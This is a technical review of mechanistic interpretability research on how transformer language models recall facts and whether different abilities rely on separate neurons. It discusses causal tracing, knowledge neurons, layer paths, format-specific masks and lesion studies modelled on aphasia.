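*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual explanation, which has three steps. In the first, enrichment, the early MLP layers add information associated with Merkel, perhaps her country, profession and party, to the vector at the last token of "Angela Merkel". This is the only position in the name that can attend to the whole name. Next, information about the relation reaches the final token, "is", where the model makes its prediction. In the last step, extraction, attention heads at "is" take the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched vector at the name.

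On this account, the model first gathers many attributes of the subject and then selects one. Several earlier lines of work led to it.

### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

The idea that MLP layers supply the attributes owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

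MLP(x) = Σ ReLU(kᵢ · x) vᵢ + b

The key kᵢ is neuron i's row of W₁, and the value vᵢ is its column of W₂. These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. The more closely the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the block adds.

In "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories", graduate students examined the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

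A neuron that responds to several patterns poorly fits the idea of a record of one fact, and the neurons also worked together. A typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top word of a layer's total output was not the top word of any single neuron in that layer.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, which fills in missing words, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their score for a neuron was

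score = w ∫ P′(αw) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of "Dublin" as a function of that activation, and P′ is its derivative. The expression equals P(w) − P(0), so it measures how much probability the answer would lose if that neuron alone were at zero.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected neurons whose attribution scores were above a fifth of the maximum on most paraphrases of a fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons.

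The number of neurons per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. A 29 percent loss also leaves most of the answer's probability intact. The score is computed for one neuron at a time, so it misses neurons that can perform the same function as each other. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes a search for pairs of such neurons, where suppressing one makes no significant difference but suppressing both does.

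Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". They also found that manipulating knowledge neurons usually shifted probabilities without changing which word the model predicted. They concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

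The grammar result shows that the method isn't specific to facts, but MLP layers could store both facts and grammar. The weak effect on predictions is a more serious problem for the claim that a few neurons store a fact.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked which activations carry a fact through the network. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

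In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves all the activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle". In the third run, the experimenter adds the noise again but restores one activation to its clean value, and lets the model compute everything after that point. Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarise the outcome:

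total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

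A restored vector contains everything the earlier layers have added to it, so a peak at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15 supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before, so the MLP blocks in between are evidently needed to retrieve the fact.

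"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any one of these layers could store any given fact equally well. The paper bases a method for editing facts on this account, although the best place to edit a fact need not be where tracing points.

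### Evidence for enrichment and extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced the flow of information in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J by blocking the last token's attention to parts of the prompt in a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced that probability by 35 to 45 percent, and the largest effect was in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the subject's attributes do.

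"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured enrichment by applying the output table to the vector at the subject's last token and taking the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". The share of the 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. Removing the outputs of ten early MLP blocks at that position reduced this share by about 88 percent, while removing the outputs of attention blocks reduced it by less than 30 percent.

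An attention block counted as extracting the answer if the top word in its output at the last token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block did this for 68.2 percent of queries, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP blocks. Before extraction, the attribute ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's vector, so the attention heads did more than copy the vector's most prominent word.

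Some attention heads may store facts themselves. In 30.2 percent of the successful extractions, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone linked the subject's tokens to the attribute. They identified 150 such heads, mostly in the upper layers. So even the standard account allows for some factual knowledge outside the MLP layers.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides extraction further, using prompts about which sport a person plays. It distinguishes heads that bring over attributes of the subject, whether or not they fit the question, from heads that respond to the relation and promote many possible answers without favouring the correct one. Other heads do both. In the Merkel prompt, one group of heads might promote various things connected with Merkel and another might promote languages. "German" would win because both groups promote it, even if neither would produce it alone.

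### The layers one fact needs

This account describes stages but doesn't specify how many layers a particular fact passes through. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can give the answer. They call this set an attribute-computation path.

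The first operation, locking, copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every later layer at the same positions. Later layers can then no longer change these vectors, but they still process the rest of the prompt. The earliest layer at which locking leaves the answer "German" intact marks the end of the path. Counting layers from zero, the average was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

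Their second operation, isolating, tests whether some of the layers before that point can be skipped. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Only the layers on the proposed path process Merkel's vectors, each taking the output of the previous layer on the path. At the layers in between, the model receives the activations for Bill Gates. If it still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel.

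The search begins at the embedding and always tries the longest jump first. In the published illustration, locking sets the end of the path at layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. The next successful jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8.

Hochman and colleagues applied the procedure to 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly without interference. The mean path length was 5.91 for Llama and 7.97 for Qwen. These figures count the embedding as a step, so they correspond to about five transformer layers for Llama and seven for Qwen. Very few facts needed only one layer.

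"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths better than Llama's. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 percent in Llama. About two thirds of Llama's paths were therefore unbroken runs of early layers, much as the standard account predicts.

They also tested whether the vector at the end of the path was enough, by inserting it into the later layers and giving all the earlier layers the wrong person's activations. It was insufficient for 44.5 percent of prompts in Llama and 56.05 percent in Qwen. Locking had left the earlier layers untouched, so later tokens could still use Merkel's activations from those layers. So for many facts, no single layer's subject vector contains all the information the rest of the model requires to retrieve the fact.

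### Alternative paths

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue past the original end point, and it found a different path for 80.1 percent of facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer of first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean final layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

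For about a third of the prompts, they could also join the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. They treat the redundancy they found as a lower bound, because the search was greedy and looked for only two kinds of path.

The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues held Merkel's vectors constant between steps instead of inserting the wrong person's activations, path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. The conflicting information in the original test may have made the models finish earlier.

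More importantly, these paths carry the answer only because the experimenter feeds an early vector into a much later layer. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a normal run may never use the deeper layers this way, and that the paths could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". The experiment shows that the deeper layers can produce the attribute, but not that the model has a backup that takes over when something fails.

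A layer on a path may not store any part of the fact. It might instead help recognise the name, put the vector into a form that a later layer can use, or make information available to later tokens. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains about 14,000 MLP neurons as well as attention heads. A path of five layers could depend on a few neurons in each or on thousands, and the method cannot distinguish these cases. The results are good evidence that recall does not take place entirely in one layer, but weaker evidence about how widely the weights involved in recalling one fact are spread.

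### Different neurons for different wordings

All of Hochman and colleagues' measurements concern one wording at a time. The method for finding knowledge neurons assumes that different wordings of a fact share the same neurons, and discards neurons that appear for only a few of them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption by finding the neurons for each paraphrase separately. Their consistency score is

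consistency = neurons found for more than one paraphrase / neurons found for any paraphrase

For example, if three paraphrases gave the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, only B would appear in more than one set, and the score would be 1/4.

With a fixed threshold, all three localization methods classified 77 percent of facts as inconsistent in Llama 3 8B, 55 percent in Llama 2 7B, and 42 percent in GPT-2. Inconsistent facts had an average score of about 0.03, and even consistent facts averaged less than 0.2 in Llama 3.

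A low score could mean that the methods are unreliable, not that the model uses different neurons. Agreement among the three methods is little evidence of their reliability, because all of them are variants of the same gradient technique. Chen and colleagues therefore also set the weights of the neurons for one wording to zero and tested the model on the other wordings. In Llama 3, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the score for the original wording was only 0.34 for inconsistent facts, so the procedure often failed to erase the fact even in the wording it targeted.

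Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are tied to the wording of a query rather than to the fact itself, and that attention helps select them. When they suppressed the attention scores that mattered most for a query, the activations of its knowledge neurons fell sharply, while those of neurons for other wordings changed little. The proposal is plausible because attention feeds into each MLP block, but it leaves open whether the other wordings rely on separate copies of the fact or reach shared information in different ways.

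### The same fact in different question formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) made a larger change to the question. They asked for the same fact in six formats: a sentence to complete, a blank to fill in, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a question asking which answer is incorrect, and a statement to judge true or false. The facts were about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments.

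The researchers first followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. They counted the model as knowing a fact in a format if the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 over ten wordings. They counted it as competent in a format once it knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

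If all formats use one shared store, a fact that the model can recall in one format should be available in any other format it is competent in. For example, if the model can complete "The capital of France is" from checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 30, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 30. But in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format, the fact had not appeared by the expected checkpoint. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the figure was 50.3 percent.

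A single shared store could also explain this. A model may still fail on three quarters of the facts when it first counts as competent in a format, so many facts would appear late in that format if the model were only slowly getting better at reading the store. Some formats also require less knowledge. A vague association may be enough to choose Paris over Hanoi, but not to produce "Paris" unaided. Consistent with this, facts that the model first knew in an open-ended format appeared on time in other formats much more often than facts it first knew in multiple-choice form.

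Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format, and found that it was not. In the final 7-billion-parameter model, the interaction between fact and format explained 23 percent of the variance, so some facts were unusually hard in particular formats. The model could be storing the same fact separately for different formats, but the interaction could also come from unusually plausible wrong options for one fact.

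### Learned masks for one fact in one format

To look for separate storage more directly, Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of MLP neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. They learned a mask, a list of which components to select, by minimising

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + 10 L(sparsity)

For the capital of France as an open question, the terms work as follows.

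- **Necessity:** setting the selected components to zero should reduce the probability of "Paris" to chance, which is zero for an open question and one quarter for a choice of four.
- **Sufficiency:** the experimenter replaces "France" with meaningless characters and copies in the selected components' activations from the intact prompt. The probability of "Paris" should return to its original level.
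- **Specificity:** neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
- **Sparsity:** the mask should select as few components as possible.

They trained each mask on five wordings, evaluated it on two others, and kept some of the other facts out of training. In their main example, official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing a mask's components lowered accuracy on the target pair of fact and format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Copying the components' activations into the damaged prompt recovered 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy.

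The pattern held for all five kinds of fact in OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 2 9B, and for two kinds in Gemma 2 27B. Masks for open-ended formats were easier to separate from the rest than masks for multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. The experiments included only facts that a model answered well in every format, so they provide little evidence about obscure or half-learned ones.

These masks generalised to new wordings, which need not contradict Chen and colleagues' findings. Elhelo and colleagues optimised each mask on five wordings at once, so it could include components that matter for all five as well as some that matter for only a few. Even when one set of components works across wordings, finding the most influential neurons for each wording separately can give different lists.

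### Shared parts that the search could miss

The main experiment trained the masks for a fact one after another and prevented overlap by barring each mask from using components that an earlier one had selected. Elhelo and colleagues repeated the search without this restriction and found almost the same effects. In this second search, the average overlap between masks for the same fact in different formats, measured as shared components divided by all components in either mask, was 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for attention heads. For random sets of neurons from the same layers, it was 0.004. Two masks of 100 neurons each would thus share about ten, compared with about one by chance.

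So the ban on overlap did not create the separation. But the search still used the specificity term, which also discourages shared components. Suppose a fact depends on a shared group of neurons S, and that open questions also use group A while multiple-choice questions also use group B. Removing S would damage answers in both formats, so the search would avoid S and return A and B. The two masks would not overlap, even though the model had a shared store.

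The sufficiency test would not reveal the omission. The activations of A come from a run with the intact prompt, so they already include the contribution of S. Copying them into the run with the damaged prompt can restore the answer even if A only passes on what S supplied.

Elhelo and colleagues have a partial reply to this. Removing A did not harm other facts in the open-question format, as it would have if A were a general mechanism for answering open questions. They argue that any mechanism specific to both a fact and a format already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it a readout instead of a store makes little difference. This argument reasonably supports the existence of format-specific components, but it doesn't rule out shared components alongside them. A search without the specificity term would better test how much the formats share. Elhelo and colleagues also accept that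 other parameters may contribute to a fact in ways their masks do not capture.

### Recall after written reasoning

A model may still be able to recover a fact that it can no longer state directly. Elhelo and colleagues repeated the ablations but let the model write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before it answered. For questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components for the tested format reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when it answered directly and by 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first.

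They then removed components belonging to a different format, choosing for each fact and condition the format whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent when the model answered directly, but by 11 to 31 percent when it reasoned first. They conclude that the model uses the components for several formats when it reasons. For example, it might state the fact as an ordinary sentence and then use it to answer a multiple-choice question.

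Both results have other possible explanations. Damage has more chances to cause a mistake in a longer answer, and always selecting the worst of several ablations exaggerates the loss where outcomes vary most. The recovery could also come from something more general than the components for other formats. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This alone raised the model's accuracy on one set of difficult factual questions from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, so extra computation helps even without useful content. Genuine reasoning helped more. Giving the model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit.

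### Redundant paths and separable components

Hochman and colleagues emphasise how many routes lead to one fact, while Elhelo and colleagues find small sets of components whose removal often destroys recall of it. The two studies asked different questions, though it may seem odd that losing a small set does so much damage when models have so many alternatives.

| | Hochman and colleagues | Elhelo and colleagues |
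|---|---|---|
| Unit | whole layer, at the subject's position | neuron or attention head |
| Question wording | one prompt at a time | several wordings in each of several formats |
| What the search favours | skipping as many layers as possible | damaging one fact in one format and sparing the rest |
| Main result | usually at least two sufficient paths | small, nearly disjoint sets for different formats |

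A mask can include neurons from any layer and is optimized to make the model fail to give the answer, so if a fact has two active routes, the search can select neurons from both. The alternative paths worked when an experimenter sent the subject's early vector directly to a deeper layer, which does not happen in an ordinary run with some neurons missing. The model also often still gave the correct answer after the ablations, most clearly in the formats where accuracy fell by only 29 percent.

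The two results are compatible because a fact could have several routes through the layers, while each question format could still depend on some components of its own. Neither result supports the idea of a dedicated module for the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German. The components selected by a mask come close to one for a single question format, since removing them has little effect on anything else. But the model can still give the fact when the format changes, so its recall doesn't depend on the same components in every format.

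It is not known whether a mask is the only set of components that can play its role within a format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search for the same fact and format while excluding the components already found. If the search kept finding new sets that were both necessary and sufficient, a small mask would be only one of several ways to disrupt the fact, and its size would be a poor measure of how much of the network the fact involves.

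## Lesion studies: whether different abilities use different neurons

An ability such as arithmetic is broader than a single fact, so it might have its own neurons even if single facts don't. To test this, researchers damage the neurons that matter for one ability and see what happens to other abilities. Neuropsychologists similarly compare which abilities patients lose and keep after a brain injury.

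An early search for such separation in language models was based mostly on what neurons represent. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied T5, a dense model, and Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts. They measured how well each neuron's activation alone predicted the answers to 576 yes/no problems about word senses, facts and standard language tasks. The best neurons for one problem were often among the best for others of the same kind, but some neurons did well on both facts and tasks.

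Zhang and colleagues sorted T5's neurons into groups without changing how the model works, and found that neurons with similar functions were concentrated in certain groups. Disturbing the 3 percent of groups or experts most linked to a function reduced performance nearly to chance.

### What a double dissociation can show

Suppose that silencing some neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact. Arithmetic may depend on neurons that grammar doesn't need, or it may just be more fragile, so that almost any damage affects it first. If silencing other neurons ruins grammar but leaves arithmetic intact, fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

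Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities use separate parts of a model. Suppose x and y are the activations of two neurons, both normally equal to 1. The model succeeds at task A if 3x + y is above 2.5, and at task B if x + 3y is above 2.5.

| Lesion | Task A: 3x + y | Task B: x + 3y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, succeeds | 4, succeeds |
| x set to zero | 1, fails | 3, succeeds |
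| y set to zero | 3, succeeds | 1, fails |

Each lesion destroys one ability and spares the other, although both tasks use both neurons. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study in which Plaut and Shallice showed something similar in a small trained network. Benchmark accuracy has the same weakness as success in this example, because the score doesn't change when damage lowers the model's preference for the right answer without reversing it.

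### Attribution patching

To find the neurons behind a task, one could patch each neuron separately, but a large model has more than a million of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It starts from a minimal pair, two prompts that are nearly identical but have different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Each neuron gets the score

score = (z − z′) × ∂m/∂z

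where z is its activation on the original prompt and z′ is its activation on the altered one. The quantity m is the model's score for the original answer, 3, minus its score for the altered answer, 1. The derivative measures how strongly m responds to a small change in the neuron. With invented numbers, a neuron that falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and has a derivative of 0.4 gets a score of 0.6, so patching it should reduce m by about 0.6.

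This is a linear approximation, and it can be wrong when a neuron's effect levels off or when another neuron can compensate. More importantly, because the method uses minimal pairs, a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero even if the task is impossible without it. For example, a neuron that detects that the answer must be a number would probably be equally active on both subtractions. The method finds the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, which may be a small part of what the task requires.

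### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that different abilities use different neurons in dense models, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

The researchers grouped the tasks by the human brain network they expected to support each one. The language tasks included subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. Formal reasoning covered arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Physical reasoning included questions about whether objects float or break, and social reasoning covered feelings, beliefs and norms. Many of these tasks have not been tested directly in brain scanners, so the grouping is partly a hypothesis.

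For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 percent of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks' neurons with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. They then ablated the top neurons for one task and measured how much accuracy fell on the others.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
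|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The overlaps are raw values, since Han and colleagues normalised them only for a diagram. An index of 12.9 percent means that two sets of 1,000 neurons share about 229, and 3.0 percent means they share about 58. So even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. But two random sets of 1,000 neurons out of a million would share only about one, so tasks from different domains still share far more top neurons than expected by chance.

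The contrast between domains is greatest among the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5 percent of neurons instead, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them.

In all six models, the ablation results show double dissociations, most clearly between language and formal reasoning. In a demonstration with one prompt, Qwen2.5-32B explained how heat ages a rubber band. Silencing language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while silencing physical reasoning neurons introduced physics errors but left the grammar correct.

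The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks make up about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between losses within and across domains was not statistically significant.

The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. In the main experiment, the ablated neurons received their activations from the altered version of the problem, which both removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared this method with two others in Qwen2.5-32B, again measuring the loss on other tasks in the same domain.

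| Domain | Values from the altered prompt | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Replacing the neurons' activations with average values or zeros caused losses of at most 1.3 points in other domains, so the damage was still selective. But it was small, and the model evidently kept most of its ability without these neurons. Silencing a task's own top neurons might reduce performance on that task more, but Han and colleagues left those cases out because they wanted to know what different tasks share.

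### Shared subject matter and shared formats

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so neurons that merely respond to the topic could produce the same groups. To address this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got both prompts of a pair right 77 percent of the time on the language tasks, but no more than 9 percent in any reasoning domain. Its reasoning scores were below the 25 percent expected from guessing because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts.

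GPT-2's neurons grouped only weakly by domain. The effect size was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in the larger models, and most of it came from language. The prompts and the method therefore don't produce four clear domains by themselves. But when a model ignores the difference between two prompts, there is little change in its output for attribution patching to trace to neurons, and its scores on the reasoning tasks may be mostly noise. GPT-2's result is therefore poor evidence about whether subject matter contributes to the grouping in models that can solve the tasks.

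For a more direct control, Han and colleagues compared neuron overlap with prompt similarity. Clustering the tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering by sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and simpler measures of similarity scored lower. Tasks in the same domain still tended to share more neurons after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity, but the coefficient for this effect was 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain part of the grouping, but not all.

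Shared formats are harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. The attribution scores also come from the last token before the answer, where neurons that handle the form of the answer are likely to be active. Asking physical and social questions in identical formats would help, or keeping the wording the same and changing only what the model has to do.

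### Arithmetic and language

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) made this second kind of comparison in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They had five models calculate the value of expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, written either in digits or in words. In another task, the models wrote out the same expressions in words without calculating them. Other tasks tested grammar and word meaning. The work was partly motivated by patients who can still do complex arithmetic after brain damage has severely impaired their grammar.

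Kisako and colleagues scored every connection between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, using a version of attribution patching that averages the derivative over several steps between two prompts. They kept the top 2.5 percent of connections as the circuit for each task. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words overlapped much more than the circuits for calculating an expression and writing it out, so overlap depended more on the operation than on the vocabulary. Because these circuits treat each MLP block as a single unit, they can't show whether two tasks use the same neurons within a block.

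They also tested whether the circuit for one task could support another. Connections in the circuit kept their original activations, while all the others received activations from the altered prompt. A score of 1 means that the model's preference for the right answer was fully intact, and 0 means that it was no better than on the altered prompt. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit taken from | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Writing out an expression | Subject-verb agreement |
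|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits were almost interchangeable, and neither supported subject-verb agreement. But the agreement circuit partly supported calculation, scoring 0.24 on calculating in digits, or 40 percent of the score of that task's own circuit. The circuit for writing out expressions, a task that requires no calculation, reached 80 percent of that score. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this circuit contained unnecessary connections, and the transfer shrank when they used the smallest circuit that worked well for each task.

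The language tasks didn't share a single circuit either. In the same model, the circuit for naming categories, as in "roses, and other flowers", scored only 0.07 on subject-verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't imply independence, because a few shared connections may strongly affect several tasks.

The study included two parsing tasks because sentences and formulas both have nested structure. In one, the models had to identify which part of a formula to calculate first. In the other, they had to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. The circuit for each task did poorly on the other. The circuit for parsing formulas also did poorly on calculation, so the models may not solve arithmetic by parsing it step by step as people learn to do.

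Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) made a broader comparison between formal language tasks, such as grammar, and functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling knowledge. According to Han and colleagues, the study found some separation between the two, but its functional category combined abilities that depend on different networks in the human brain.

### A direction for logical validity

Abilities can also separate along directions that run across many neurons. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for the fewest dimensions of the residual stream that a model needs to judge whether a short argument is valid. At one layer, they replaced the stream h at every token with

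μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average stream on unrelated text and the columns of U are the directions to keep. Training chose U so that the model's answers changed as little as possible.

Keeping only two of 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or only one at layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B, preserved the models' accuracy of about 99 percent on the arguments, while performance on factual questions, word memory and multiplication collapsed. Removing only these dimensions reduced accuracy on the arguments to 51 percent, about the level of guessing, but left the other tasks largely unaffected. The results were similar for arguments made of nonsense words.

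This is a double dissociation, but one lesion removes only one or two dimensions while the other removes thousands. One or two dimensions also seem too few to perform a whole inference. Probes could already read an argument's validity from the activations at around this depth, so the dimensions may encode a result that earlier layers computed. Both lesions reduced performance on a task with several steps of deduction, so that task needed both these dimensions and others.

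The models answered "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, so removing the dimensions might have impaired their ability to choose between those labels. In the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the corresponding dimensions ruined answers to factual questions when the options were "1" and "2", but not when they were "A" and "B", so those dimensions seem to encode the choice of label. At layer 22, removing the two dimensions left answers to factual questions with the same number labels largely intact, so the label can't explain the main result.

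### Simulated aphasia

Studies of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, give less orderly results. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and ungrammatical, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but often makes little sense. If a language model handled grammar and meaning in separate parts, damaging different parts should produce each type of aphasia.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the dense model OLMo with OLMoE, a mixture of experts. They trained copies of each on transcripts from people with one type of aphasia and ranked each model's parts by their contribution to that training. They then damaged the top-ranked parts in the original models.

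In the dense model, the top 2 percent of parts for each type were linked to many grammatical phenomena, and these links were very similar for the two types. Damaging either set eventually lowered scores on a clinical language test to similar levels. In the mixture-of-experts model, the two sets differed more in their links to grammar, and damaging the Wernicke set lowered scores faster than damaging the other set.

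However, the experts are far larger than the units in the dense model, which were individual neurons or small groups of them. Removing one of these units may change accuracy on a grammar test so little that the ranking is mostly noise, which would also make the dense model's profile look diffuse.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich as a patient with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia might. A classifier trained on clinical transcripts guided the search in 11 models. A median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller of the two sets, one for each aphasia, were also in the larger, three times what chance would produce. If removing a head made the speech more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too.

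The type of aphasia also depended on the prompt. Lesions that produced Broca-like or Wernicke-like speech on one narrative also damaged language on other prompts, but produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. Steering with a direction for each type worked better on new prompts. Among coherent answers, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in 65 percent of Broca answers and 63 percent of Wernicke answers. However, the directions for the two types were very similar.

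These results suggest that language doesn't divide neatly into a part for grammar and a part for meaning, at least when the units are attention heads. They are compatible with the separation between language and reasoning that Han and colleagues found, because both types of aphasia fall within the language domain.

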